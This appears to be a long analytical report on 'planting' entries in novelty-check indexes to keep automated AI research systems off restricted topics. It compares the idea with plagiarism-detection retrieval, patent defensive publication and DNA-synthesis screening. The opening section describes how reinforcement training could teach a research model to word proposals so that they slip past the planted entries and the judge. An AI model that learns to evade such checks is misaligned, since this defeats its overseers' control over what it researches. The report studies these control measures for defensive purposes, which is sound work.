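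Training could also make misses more common. All three studies use versions of group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a check catches 92% of disguised kite proposals and the outcomes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one in a group of eight gets through. If the proposals are otherwise equally good, training reinforces the one that got through, and the next group contains more like it. The catch rate then falls as training continues, even though the planted entries and the judge have not changed.

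If an operator kept planted entries out of the training reward and used them only to filter finished proposals, the model would get no direct reward for wording that evades those entries. But training would also no longer discourage restricted topics, so planting would lose its main advantage over an ordinary filter.

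## Finding reworded sources in a large corpus

In the audit by Liu and colleagues, CLAIMNOV caught 97% of disguised papers, but each pool held at most 20 papers, so the search step could hardly miss the source. An operator might add a few hundred planted entries to an index of many thousands of ordinary papers. If the search ranks a planted entry too low, the judge never reads it. The best evidence on this problem comes from plagiarism detection, which also involves finding the source of a reworded text in a large collection. These studies didn't use papers chosen to keep a system off a topic, so applying their results to planting is an inference.

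### The PAN 2026 task

PAN is a long-running series of competitions in digital text forensics. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which LLMs wrote new papers by merging two to four real ones, and teams had to find the originals in a corpus of 100,000 scientific articles. Six teams made 26 submissions.

The organisers chose related papers for each merger but avoided near-duplicates. To merge three papers, an LLM combined the first two and then combined the result with the third. At each step, it merged the two abstracts and shortened the merged abstract to about a third of its length. It then wrote a full paper from that abstract and the source texts, which it was told to paraphrase. The last source therefore influences the final paper most.

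This process produced 898 usable papers, and the organisers kept 200 as the main queries. After a length filter, two LLMs scored the remaining papers on criteria such as how many searchable clues they contained and how widely the clues were spread. A third LLM then made the final selection. The scoring penalised papers whose sources were too obvious, but overall it favoured papers with traceable sources, so the same search systems would probably do worse on papers not selected this way.

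The main measure for planting is *recall at 10*, the share of a query's true sources that appear in the first ten results, averaged over all queries. If a generated kite paper merges papers on tails, bridles and gusts, and the top ten results include the papers on tails and gusts but not the one on bridles, recall at 10 for that query is 2/3.

| System | What it matches | Recall at 10, main set | Recall at 100, main set | Recall at 10, one-shot set |
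|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP | Words and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 0.854 | 0.963 | not run |
| Team FosuAI | Words, one paragraph at a time | 0.630 | not given | 0.775 |
| Team ENGsTF | Words and E5 embeddings | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.774 |
| Baseline | Words (BM25) | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.550 |
| Baseline | LinQ embeddings | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.533 |
| Team ENGsTF | E5 embeddings only | 0.433 | 0.676 | 0.534 |
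| Baseline | Numbers only | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.087 |

JLP's system put about twice as many sources in the top ten as E5 embeddings did alone. If a planted entry were as hard to find as these sources, a novelty check that used only the embeddings and covered the top ten results would miss it more than half the time.

A search that usually finds at least one of a proposal's sources may still miss the planted one. For papers with three sources, most teams' systems often found the last source merged but neither of the first two. A research proposal could combine a planted kite paper with two permitted papers on weather. If the search returned only the weather papers, the judge could not tell that the proposal included a restricted topic.

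### Why sentences and words help

JLP's system uses each sentence of the generated paper as a separate query. It searches for matching words in the full texts and for similar embeddings among individual paragraphs. It then gives each source points based on how highly it ranks, and adds them up. In the team's tests, single sentences worked better than passages of up to ten sentences or whole documents, probably because a sentence in a merged paper often draws on only one source, while an embedding of the whole paper mixes them all.

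Later work on the same data supports this explanation. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), who count 86,822 articles in the corpus, ran the same embedding model with whole documents and with sentences as queries. Recall at 10 rose from 0.520 with documents to 0.732 with sentences, while word matching improved less, from 0.519 to 0.604. With LinQ, the embedding model that scored 0.445 as a baseline, they reached 0.844 by comparing sentences with short chunks of the sources.

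What text a system embeds seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses embeddings, so the 0.433 result doesn't show that embeddings are bad at finding reworded sources. For planting, this suggests searching with each sentence or claim of a proposal separately. If a proposal about measuring wind includes two sentences on kite tails, an embedding of the whole text will mostly reflect the wind measurements, but a search with those two sentences could still find the planted entry.

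Word matching did surprisingly well. LinQ had been the best model in the previous year's task, where teams received each generated paper with its source and had to align the matching passages. But it did worse than plain word matching when the system had to find the source first. Adding word matching to E5 embeddings raised ENGsTF's recall at 10 from 0.433 to 0.612.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute word matching's strong results to the subject matter. Two-thirds of the generated papers drew on physics, and almost a third on computer science. Papers in these fields are full of technical terms that paraphrases tend to keep, especially when the text is long. LLMs also rarely change numbers. But matching numbers alone found only 17% of the sources, so numbers are useful mainly as an additional clue.

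A research proposal may contain few of these clues, because it has no results yet and a system that has never read the planted entry would match its numbers only by chance. A paper generated from a kite study might keep the phrase "yaw oscillation", a tail length of 3.2 metres and a wind speed of 7 metres per second, while a proposal for a similar study might only suggest that "extra drag behind a tethered surface could steady it".

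Length also affects whether a search finds the source. According to PAN's official task page, *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), the corpus contains the texts of papers and the queries are complete generated documents. A search can therefore fail on most sentences of a document and still find the source through the rest. The proposals in the audit by Liu and colleagues had only 150 to 400 words, and a planted entry might be a single abstract. Planting does have one advantage, because a proposal about a single restricted topic doesn't dilute it with three others. Still, planted entries in a large index would probably be harder to find than the PAN sources.

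### Less controlled papers

The organisers also built a less restrictive set, in which one LLM received three source papers in a single prompt and wrote a new paper from them. The results were not selected for traceable clues. After faulty outputs were removed, 543 queries remained. The organisers later found invalid queries in the set and published corrected results, which the table shows.

Most systems had higher recall at 10 on these papers than on the main set, but they ranked the first correct source lower. For FosuAI's system, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct source) fell from 0.935 to 0.774. There were also more queries on which every system failed. The LLM was free to ignore some sources and invent material, so Greiner-Petter and colleagues can't guarantee that every source is reflected in the text.

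An operator should worry most about the queries on which every system fails. An average recall of 0.775 could mean that the search finds most kite proposals but almost always misses one kind. A research system that repeatedly generated that kind would get past the check far more often than the average suggests. JLP's system might have done better on this set, but the organisers did not run it there.

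### What people found when told to look

Gupta and Pruthi provide a human comparison. They told 13 experts to look for similarities to existing work, whereas earlier studies had asked experts how novel and feasible LLM-generated ideas were. The 12 confirmed cases described earlier are 24% of the 50 documents. Including matches that the original authors had not verified raises the share to 36%.

These figures suggest that a deliberate search for sources can find copying that an ordinary review would overlook. They don't measure the experts' recall, because nobody knows how many copied documents they missed. One of the reworded documents uses a new name, "resonance graph", for something in the earlier work. A search for that name probably wouldn't find the original, but an expert who knows the method could recognise it from how it works.

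In a controlled test, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an LLM system that answers questions from scientific literature, detected none of the papers that an LLM had deliberately reworded. The two LLM judges described earlier did much better when they were given the source than when they had to search for it. If they recognised sources equally well in both conditions, one judge's searches found about 58% of the sources and the other's about 77%. Gupta and Pruthi therefore identify retrieval as the bottleneck.

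Later systems are much better at finding reworded sources. Guo and colleagues reached a recall at 10 of 0.904 on the PAN data by combining several searches and reordering the top 1,000 results. That score isn't directly comparable with the figures from Gupta and Pruthi, who used a different set of papers and a live literature database.

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of retrieval more cleanly in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. They tested the same judge on 58 ideas that were not novel, giving it ten papers chosen by a different search method each time. The judge identified three of the ideas as not novel with keyword search alone, and 52 with the full system. The full system collects papers through several kinds of search, uses embeddings to choose the closest 100, and has an LLM pick ten by comparing their purpose, mechanism, evaluation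 and application with those of the idea.

When Shahid and colleagues removed only the LLM's reordering, the judge caught six ideas, even though on average about eight of the ten papers stayed the same. Apparently the other two often included the paper that mattered. This is promising for planting because it suggests that a better search could find many entries that a simple one misses. However, all 58 ideas were old, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure false alarms.

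Reordering can also make a search worse. When ENGsTF replaced the original scores with a reranking model's scores, recall at 10 fell from 0.648 to 0.565. Blending the two sets of scores raised it to 0.671. An operator should test any reranker with the planted entries before relying on it.

### Search and judgement fail separately

A judge can fail even when the search has found the right papers. In another test, Shahid and colleagues compared several prompts on 32 ideas, using the same ten papers per idea for every prompt, so the search could not affect the comparison. Their own prompt matched the experts' verdicts 81% of the time, compared with 47% for the AI Scientist's. The prompt by Si and colleagues scored 78% with GPT-4o but 56% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

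Deciding what counts as a match is part of the difficulty. Shahid and colleagues treat an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. Under that rule, a kite proposal could count as novel just by including a new way to test the planted design. An operator who wants to block the whole topic would need a judge with a broader definition of a match.

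Guo and colleagues' method shows a related problem. A language model first estimates the probability of a suspicious text P on its own, and then estimates it again after reading a possible source S. The gain is

D = log p(P | S) − log p(P).

If P reuses material from S, reading S should make P easier to predict. Guo and colleagues tested whether the method was just detecting a shared topic by applying it to 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event. The most selective version of the method flagged two pairs, while word matching flagged 71%.

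This result is very good for plagiarism detection but could be a disadvantage for planting, because a research system that comes up with a kite experiment independently is like a second journalist covering the same event. A judge that checks for copying might correctly find none and let the proposal through. The operator needs a judge that checks whether the proposal covers the restricted topic, regardless of where the idea came from.

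As with the steps of the AI Scientist's literature check, the success rates multiply:

P(blocked) = P(search finds the entry) × P(judge recognises it, given that the search found it).

Suppose a research system generates 100 kite proposals, the search finds a planted entry for 60 of them, and the judge recognises 90% of those matches. The check blocks 54 proposals and lets 46 through, 40 because the search missed the planted entry and six because the judge didn't recognise the match. With a perfect judge, the check would still block only 60. With the original judge and a search that finds entries for 85% of proposals, it would block 76 or 77. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a judge's high score on a small pool can be misleading.

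The judge's success rate should be measured on proposals for which the search found the entry. These may be easier than average to judge, because wording close enough for a search to match is probably also easier for a judge to recognise. If so, multiplying the search's success rate by the judge's rate on all proposals could underestimate how many proposals the check blocks.

Giving the judge more results might help, since JLP's recall rises from 0.854 at 10 results to 0.963 at 100. But Shahid and colleagues warn that LLMs can overlook instructions when a prompt contains many papers. Suppose that reading 100 results raises the search rate in the improved-search example from 85% to 96%. The check would then block more proposals only if the judge still recognised at least 80% of the entries it received.

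The private pool described earlier avoids much of the search problem, because the planted entries in it don't compete with 100,000 ordinary papers. With only a few hundred entries, the system could compare each one with every proposal, though the judge would still have to recognise the matches. An operator who can only add text to a large shared index can't use a private pool, and should first test the search by checking how often the planted entries appear in the results for reworded proposals.

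## Defensive publication in patent law

Companies have long used a method similar to planting, which lawyers call *defensive publication*, against their competitors. Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, so a company can publish a description of an invention to prevent anyone from patenting it later. Patent offices and courts have had to decide how much such a description must contain, and an operator who writes planted entries has to make a similar decision. Patent rules govern legal rights, not research software, so everything that follows about planting is an inference.

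*Prior art* is the earlier material that a patent examiner may compare with an application, such as patents, publications and products on sale. An earlier document *anticipates* an invention if it discloses all of it, and the invention then fails the novelty requirement. *Anticipation* (2017), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, requires every element of the claimed invention to appear in a single document. Two documents that each disclose half of the invention don't anticipate it, although together they may make it obvious, which is a separate reason to refuse a patent. The LLM judges that look for one paper with the same problem and approach apply a similar test.

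### IBM's bulletin

IBM ran a very large defensive publication programme. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, trace it to a 1956 antitrust settlement that required IBM to license its patents to anyone who applied. This made patents less valuable to IBM, but a competitor's patent could still stop it from using its own inventions. So in 1958 it began publishing the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, a journal aimed at the US patent office.

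At IBM, committees of technical and legal staff decided whether to patent each invention, publish it or do nothing. In 1958 IBM filed patent applications for 378 inventions and published 119. By 1967 it was publishing 72% of the inventions it either filed or published. Publication peaked in 1990, when IBM published 4,229 inventions and patented only about one in five. Researchers had a reason to cooperate, because IBM's internal reward scheme gave three points for a patent, one for a defensive publication and none for a scientific paper.

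Defensive publications resemble planted entries in form. They are short and easy to write, and they often omit the names of the company and the inventors. But IBM published real inventions so that it could keep using them, while an operator plants entries so that the system will avoid a topic. A defensive publication can keep others from patenting an invention, but it doesn't stop them from researching it, and the description may even help them.

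Defensive publication can still make the research less profitable. The Japan Patent Office's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), a commissioned study of AI and inventions, includes interviews with 11 companies and research institutes. Pharmaceutical companies warned that without patents on compounds invented by AI, they might not recover the cost of turning those compounds into medicines. However, IBM kept investing in research for decades while publishing most of its inventions, although poor returns eventually threatened its central laboratory. Planting has a similar weakness in systems that also reward usefulness, because they may keep exploring a topic that no longer counts as novel.

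### What a document must contain

A document anticipates an invention only if it is *enabling*. According to the USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), it must allow a person of ordinary skill in the field to make the invention without undue experimentation, so merely naming the invention is not enough. In *Elan v. Mayo* (2003), which concerned a genetically modified mouse, the court held that an earlier document could not anticipate the mouse unless it enabled a skilled reader to produce one.

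In a 1962 case about roses, catalogues had printed colour pictures of the flowers more than a year before the breeder applied for a patent. The court held that the catalogues did not anticipate the roses, because they left out the grafting information other breeders needed to reproduce the plants. In a 1992 case about cotton, publications counted as enabling because the seeds were on sale and a skilled grower could raise the plants from them. How much a document has to explain therefore depends on what its readers already know and can obtain.

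A published description can block a patent even if its author never made the invention or proved that it works. This is encouraging for planted entries about experiments nobody has done. But evidence that skilled people tried the method and failed can show that the description was not enabling.

The European Patent Office (EPO) similarly holds that printing the name or formula of a chemical compound does not make the compound known unless a skilled reader could also prepare it (EPO, *Enabling disclosure of a prior-art document*). Under decision G 1/23, however, a product already on the market can now count as prior art even if nobody could reproduce it (Reddie & Grose, *Updated EPO Guidelines come into force on 1 April 2026*, 2026).

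The second rule is that a general description does not usually anticipate a specific version. The EPO's *Generic disclosure and specific examples* illustrates this with metal and copper. A document that mentions only metal does not normally take away the novelty of copper, whereas a document about copper takes away the novelty of metal as a general concept, but not of any other metal. The EPO's *Generic disclosure* cites a decision that found a description may still be general even if it leaves only two alternatives.

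US law is more flexible. Under the USPTO's *Genus-Species Situations* (2022), whether a broad description anticipates a specific version depends on the facts, including how large a skilled person would consider the general class. The description can do so if that person would "at once envisage" the specific version.

### A kite tail under both rules

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a kite tail with a coiled nylon spring that lets it lengthen in gusts. Kite makers know how to make steel springs for this purpose, but nobody has published a way to make a nylon one that stretches without breaking.

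| Earlier publication | Does it anticipate the nylon-spring tail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A kite tail that changes length in flight" | No | It is too general |
| "A kite tail that lengthens in gusts by means of a coiled nylon spring" | No | It names every part, but a kite maker could not make the spring |
| The same sentence, with the spring's thickness, number of turns and heat treatment | Yes | It is specific, and a kite maker could follow it |
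| Full instructions for a tail with a coiled steel spring | No | It describes a different version |

The third publication is the only one that anticipates the invention and the only one that teaches a kite maker how to build it. If kite makers already knew how to make nylon springs, the second publication would be enough, but a single sentence would then also tell them everything they needed.

The fourth publication would anticipate a broader claim to a tail with any coiled spring. A detailed entry can therefore block a broad claim but leave most specific versions open. A restricted topic with five possible materials, four spring shapes and three ways of attaching the tail would have 60 versions, and an operator bound by patent rules might have to describe each one. The steel instructions might still help an examiner show that a nylon version was obvious, but the examiner would have to justify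 the change from steel to nylon.

### Blocking and teaching

These rules suggest a dilemma for planting. A vague entry may block nothing, but an entry detailed enough to block a specific idea may also teach it. Under the enabling rule, a document anticipates an invention only if it teaches a skilled reader how to carry the invention out, so a planted entry that met the same standard would be a set of instructions for the restricted research.

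A novelty check does not have to use this standard. If blocking an idea takes less detail than teaching it, the operator can write entries with enough detail to block the idea but not enough to teach it. The audit by Liu and colleagues suggests this is possible, because several of its LLM judges recognised disguised papers from abstracts alone, and abstracts rarely contain enough detail to reproduce a machine-learning method. The evidence is weaker for ideas that a system reaches independently.

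Even patent law is less strict in practice than the enabling rule suggests. USPTO examiners may presume that a document is enabling, and the applicant then has to show that it is not. A document that is not enabling can still count when the examiner decides whether an invention is obvious. A research system usually has nobody to object on its behalf, so a vague planted entry might block an idea because no step in the pipeline checks whether the entry explains how to do anything.

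The operator can also lower b deliberately by telling an LLM judge to reject every proposal about kite tails that change length. Any of the four publications in the table would then be enough, even the first, which teaches very little. But the judge would raise more false alarms, such as rejecting a study of decorative tails that unroll at festivals. The loss depends on how much permitted research lies near the restricted topic, and for some topics an operator might reasonably accept it.

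A looser rule doesn't help when t is very low. Suppose kite makers already have suitable springs but have never thought of letting a tail lengthen in gusts. The general idea is then the valuable part, and even a vague entry reveals it. The same entry could be harmless to a beginner and very useful to an expert, so an operator should judge t by what the most capable likely reader already knows. This may be the hardest part of writing planted entries, because the operator has to guess which missing detail is holding other people back.

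Patent law also differs from planting in that prior art generally has to be public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Feeding and Generating AI Creates Patent Application Challenges*, AI-generated text counts as a printed publication only if an interested person could find it with reasonable diligence. A private pool of planted entries would fail this test, but a novelty check can still use it. The operator can therefore include more detail than would be safe to publish, although anyone who obtained the entries could still learn from them.

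### Machine-generated prior art

A program can produce defensive publications much faster than IBM's committees could. *All Prior Art*, a project by the artist and engineer Alexander Reben, takes language from the whole database of US patents and published applications, recombines it into descriptions of possible inventions and publishes the results. The aim is to make the ideas unpatentable, especially for people who buy or file patents only to demand money from others. According to the project's description, most of the inventions will be nonsensical, but generating millions of them costs almost nothing and makes it more likely that some will be valid prior art.

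Quartz's *A clever algorithm generating millions of random ideas is turning the tables* puts the number of posted ideas at 4.2 million. *Computer Generated Prior Art*, a commentary by the law firm Nutter, puts the program's speed at about 36,000 ideas a minute, so it could produce that many in under two hours. Nutter calls the overwhelming majority of the ideas gibberish and doubts that the rest would count as enabling.

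Examiners may also never see a defensive publication. In NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016), Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that examiners tend to search a narrow range of sources, such as technical journals. IBM avoided this problem by writing its defensive publications for the patent office. Planted entries in a large shared index can be missed in the same way.

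Mass generation could solve the coverage problem in planting with little effort. At 36,000 entries a minute, a program could write the 9.8 million entries needed for the ten-dimensional region in the maze example in about four and a half hours. Random recombination would leave gaps, though, and nonsensical entries would match few real proposals. A modern LLM could write much better entries, but the operator would then be using it to generate restricted ideas in bulk, which is close to what planting is meant to prevent, and the best entries would be the most dangerous to leak.

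Patent offices have not settled whether AI-generated content can count as prior art. *Prior art problems* (Mehta, 2024) reports that on 30 April 2024 the USPTO asked for public comments on AI and prior art. According to Solve Intelligence's *Attention Is All You Need*, one of its questions was whether prior art has to be created by a human. Nearly two years later, a study for the Japan Patent Office found no statute, examination guideline or court decision on the matter in Japan, the United States, Germany, China, South Korea or the EPO's system.

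None of the companies or the five legal experts interviewed for the study wanted to exclude a document from prior art just because an AI wrote it. Many companies did worry that floods of false or unworkable descriptions would block sound applications and make searches more expensive. Most thought the existing enabling rule could deal with this. Some in chemistry and pharmaceuticals added that a compound merely listed in a database should not count as prior art.

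A novelty check without an enablement requirement lacks this protection. If an operator generated thousands of poor entries about kites, an LLM judge might accept them all as earlier work and reject permitted research that none of them anticipated.

### Keeping dangerous inventions secret

Governments withhold inventions whose publication could endanger national security. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can issue a *secrecy order*, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and delays the patent while the order lasts. Planting restricted topics in a public index would instead make those topics public.

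Japan also has a system for keeping sensitive patent applications unpublished. The Japan Intellectual Property Association says it prevents leaks while preserving an application's status as the earlier filing, and puts the number of unpublished applications at no more than 200 a year. This system is closer to a private pool than defensive publication is, because an application can keep its place ahead of later ones while its contents stay secret.

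A secrecy order also restricts the inventor directly, whereas a defensive publication leaves everyone free to continue. Officials withhold an invention because they consider it dangerous, even if it is new, so they don't have to pretend that somebody has already invented it.

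## DNA synthesis screening against a hidden list

An operator with a private pool of planted entries has to compare every new proposal with those entries without revealing them. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, and a system called SecureDNA lets them check orders against a list of hazards they never see. SecureDNA screens DNA sequences, not research ideas, so its relevance to planting is an inference.

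### Why companies screen orders

DNA synthesis companies make molecules from sequences that customers send them. Most customers do ordinary research, but some sequences could help someone build a dangerous organism, so many companies check orders before filling them. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls this screening a critical control point, presumably because a digital design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into DNA.

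Screening is not universal. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, note that no law requires it. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a policy paper from a US think tank, argues for making it mandatory. It also recommends that policies leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through. An operator could apply the same advice by disclosing that it plants entries but not which topics they cover.

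A list that brings many hazards together is itself sensitive, though people disagree about how sensitive. SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret is not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The exceptions are a few newly discovered hazards and the listed variants of known hazards, since knowing which variants are listed would help someone avoid them. Sherman and colleagues consider secrecy an important goal and point out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret.

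Planted entries are probably more sensitive than the hazard list. A novelty check may recognise a published topic without a planted entry, so planting is most useful for topics that nobody has published. A pool of planted entries would therefore consist largely of the kind of information that even SecureDNA's developers want to protect.

### Exact matching with predicted variants

SecureDNA cuts each order into overlapping windows as short as 30 letters and checks the list for exact matches. A 1,000-letter order contains 971 windows of that length. Short windows make it harder to obtain a hazard by ordering it in pieces.

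Exact matching alone would miss a hazardous window with one changed letter. In *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening*, Gretton, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore also list variants of each hazardous window that they predict would still work. They exclude any window or variant that also occurs in a known harmless gene.

These exclusions keep false alarms down. SecureDNA's developers have run the system on 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The system checks a window starting at almost every letter, so one false alarm per million windows would have produced about 67 for experts to review. Because the list contains nothing that matches a known harmless gene, a false alarm should arise only from a harmless sequence that the developers had no record of. The MIT Media Lab, which hosts a description of the project, considers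 the method accurate enough to run without human review.

The developers choose some of the listed variants at random and keep the choice secret. Someone trying to get around the list has to guess how many changes are enough, and each extra change makes the result less likely to work.

To test this, Gretton and colleagues chose nine windows to protect from the genome of a virus that infects only bacteria. A red team trying to defeat the screening designed up to 21,000 mutants per window, and the researchers measured how well the mutants functioned. They estimate from the results that a test database of windows from regulated pathogens would block 99.999% of functional attacks. If attempts were independent, a thousand of them would have about a 1% chance of producing a success. At the 92% catch rate that CLAIMNOV achieved on the hardest disguises, a thousand attempts would be practically certain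 to produce one. Gretton and colleagues developed the screening themselves and extrapolated the 99.999% from a single virus, but planting would look much weaker than the screening even if the true figure were considerably lower.

### Hiding both sides

The matching uses scrambled codes. A secret key determines the code for each window, and several servers each hold part of the key. Together they help the synthesis company compute the codes for its order without seeing the order or revealing the key. The company then compares its codes with a database of hazards scrambled in the same way, so it doesn't see the list, and the people who run the database don't see the order. Customers may regard their orders as trade secrets, and Sherman and colleagues had the impression that the developers cared most about keeping orders private, because companies might not adopt the system otherwise.

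Whoever compiles the list still sees all of it in readable form. Anyone with access to the system could also learn about the list by submitting guesses, so SecureDNA limits the number of queries.

Sherman and colleagues examined the software around the cryptography. They did not break the cryptography, but found that the system's login procedure verified only one of the two parties. The servers could not verify who was querying them, and under some conditions an attacker could get around the query limits. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. The study did not cover the biological design of the list or the non-public monitoring that the developers say they rely on to detect unusual behaviour. An operator who encrypts a pool of planted entries could make a similar mistake, for instance by giving too many accounts access to the novelty check.

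NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* also provides some independent evidence on how well companies screen. It describes monthly tests that the US standards agency began in August 2025 with SecureDNA and two other organisations. Companies label 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are known to be hazardous, 200 are known to be harmless and the rest are ungraded. As of July 2026, the median company had a sensitivity (the share of hazards it flagged) of 0.9675 and an accuracy of 0.9788. If accuracy covers the 400 graded sequences, a typical company missed six or seven hazards and wrongly flagged about two harmless sequences. The results cover companies in general, so they don't measure SecureDNA itself.

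To pass, a company needs a sensitivity above 0.95 but an accuracy of only just over 0.75, so it could flag every hazard and almost half of the harmless sequences and still pass. An operator who cares far more about avoiding restricted topics than about losing harmless research might set a similar standard for planted entries.

A flagged order can still be filled. When NIST ordered viral fragments for its reference materials, the company followed up with NIST on nine of the twelve orders before supplying them. SecureDNA can also exempt qualified customers for particular sequences. Planting has no natural equivalent, because a novelty score doesn't depend on who is asking. If a supervised team had permission to study kites, the operator would have to run the team's novelty check without the planted entries.

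### Why ideas are harder to match

DNA is easy to cut into standard units because everyone writes it in the same four letters, but research ideas have no standard form. An operator could cut texts into windows of five words and look for exact matches, but this would have missed almost all the full paraphrases in the audit by Liu and colleagues.

Predicting variants would help a little. The sentence "Longer tails steady kites in gusts" has five main words, and five choices for each would give 5⁵ = 3,125 versions. An LLM could quickly write them all, and they would be easy to store, but none would match the paraphrase "Extra drag behind a tethered surface damps its swing."

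A more basic difference is that enough changes to a hazardous DNA sequence will probably stop it from working, whereas a kite experiment works equally well however somebody describes it. Not knowing which variants are listed constrains an attacker only because each extra change to the sequence is risky. A system could reword a text proposal as thoroughly as needed without that risk.

Another of SecureDNA's measures may transfer better. The developers periodically replace the variants on the list, so knowledge of the old ones goes out of date. An operator could also rewrite the planted entries periodically, which might stop a model trained against the novelty check from learning to exploit fixed gaps. However, Sherman and colleagues point out that replacing SecureDNA's variants doesn't protect the original hazards, which stay on the list, and the restricted topics would stay the same too.

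The operator could also exclude harmless matches, as DNA screening does, by running the novelty check on a collection of permitted papers and rewriting any planted entry that causes a rejection. If an entry on gusts blocked a paper on weather balloons, the operator could narrow the entry to gusts acting on kites. This would take more work than it does for DNA because an LLM judge would have to make the comparisons, and narrower entries would leave more of the restricted topic uncovered.

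An LLM might be able to give ideas a standard form by reducing each proposal to an object, a change and an outcome, such as *kite*, *tail length* and *stability*, which the system could compare exactly. But the match would fail if the LLM wrote *drag device* for one proposal and *tail* for another. The idea atoms of Artiles and colleagues are closer to a standard form because their vocabulary is fixed, although a different corpus would produce different atoms. A small vocabulary also makes a hidden list easy to guess if no secret key protects it, because a computer could try every set of three atoms in seconds.

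### What hashing destroys

A *hash* is a fixed-length code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash. With a good hash function, recovering the text from its hash is impractical, although anyone can test a guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Changing even one letter gives an unrelated hash, so an ordinary hash hides a planted entry but also removes all information about which texts resemble it.

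*Locality-sensitive hashing* keeps some of that information by giving similar items similar codes. In one common version, each bit records which side of a random plane an embedding lies on. If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, a given bit matches with probability 1 − θ/180. The operator can flip some of the stored bits at random to make the code more private.

The table applies this to the sentences from the first section, with "The weather is lovely today." as the hidden entry. In the last column, a quarter of the stored bits are flipped.

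| Candidate | Matching bits, ordinary hash | Matching bits, locality-sensitive hash | The same, after random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather is lovely today." | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| "It's so sunny outside!" | about 50% | 73% | 62% |
| "He drove to the stadium." | about 50% | 53% | 52% |

Under the ordinary hash, the paraphrase looks no closer to the entry than the unrelated sentence does. The locality-sensitive hash separates them by 20 percentage points, and the random flips reduce this to 10. In a 64-bit code, chance typically moves a score by about six points, so the flips would often make the two hard to tell apart. Longer codes would make them easier to tell apart but would also reveal more about the entry.

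### Private similarity search and its cost

Cui and Dinh (2026), in *MESS*, build a search system on this principle. It converts embeddings into binary codes, applies locality-sensitive hashing and random changes, and searches the altered codes directly, to hide the data, queries and access patterns from an untrusted company hosting the database. Avoiding encryption gives it up to 15 times less delay than the best earlier systems they compared it with. It would suit an operator who wanted to keep planted entries on rented computers.

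Other systems use *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets them compute with a query while it stays encrypted. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched a billion embeddings this way in 2.3 seconds per query. At that speed, running one search for each of the 4,000 ideas in Si and colleagues' pipeline would take about two and a half hours. Searching separately for ten sentences from each idea, which worked better in the plagiarism studies, would take about 26 hours.

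Encryption barely reduced accuracy, with a recall at 10 of 0.9045 compared with 0.906 for the same search without encryption. But this recall measures how often the search finds the nearest embeddings, not whether those embeddings include the source of a paraphrase. If an exact search would find the right planted entry for 60% of kite proposals, a search with a recall of 0.90 might find it for about 54%.

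Searching this quickly also leaks information. Scoring a billion embeddings under encryption would be far too slow, so the system first picks a few promising groups of entries, and an observer can see which groups it opens. The observer could use this to reconstruct 72% of the map of which groups lie next to each other. Opening extra groups as decoys reduced this to about 2%, but only if the decoys followed a fixed scheme. If they were chosen naively, an observer could defeat the protection by repeating a query.

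A pool of a few hundred planted entries should avoid this problem, since the system could score every entry each time, and the access pattern would then reveal nothing. *Holo-NN* (Gipson, 2026) simplifies the computation further by reducing an encrypted search to a single matrix-vector multiplication, with no repeated exchanges between the two sides. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to planting.

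A bigger difficulty is that the encryption used by Isozaki and colleagues hides the query from the server but doesn't hide the list from whoever runs the server. The sender of the query can also read the results. Several laboratories sharing one list of restricted topics could use the method to check unpublished ideas without revealing them to the list's keeper, but each laboratory would still learn which entries came closest to its own ideas.

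None of these systems includes an LLM judge, which would normally have to read the planted entry and the proposal in plain text. To keep the entries encrypted throughout, an operator would have to decide by similarity alone, which worked much worse than an LLM judge in the audit by Liu and colleagues. Private search can therefore protect the step that finds candidate entries, but the decision still needs a trusted computer.

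### Deciding who may read the entries

People also need to read planted entries, for example to update them or to audit the rejections they cause. Biosecurity has a working model for this. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that AI-redesigned sequences escaped some screening tools and that a team from several organisations then updated those tools. The researchers did not want to publish all their data and methods, but other scientists needed enough access to check and extend the work.

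In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the researchers describe their arrangement with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, for controlling access to restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The rules also provide for declassifying material when the risk subsides and for transferring it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. The researchers provided an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

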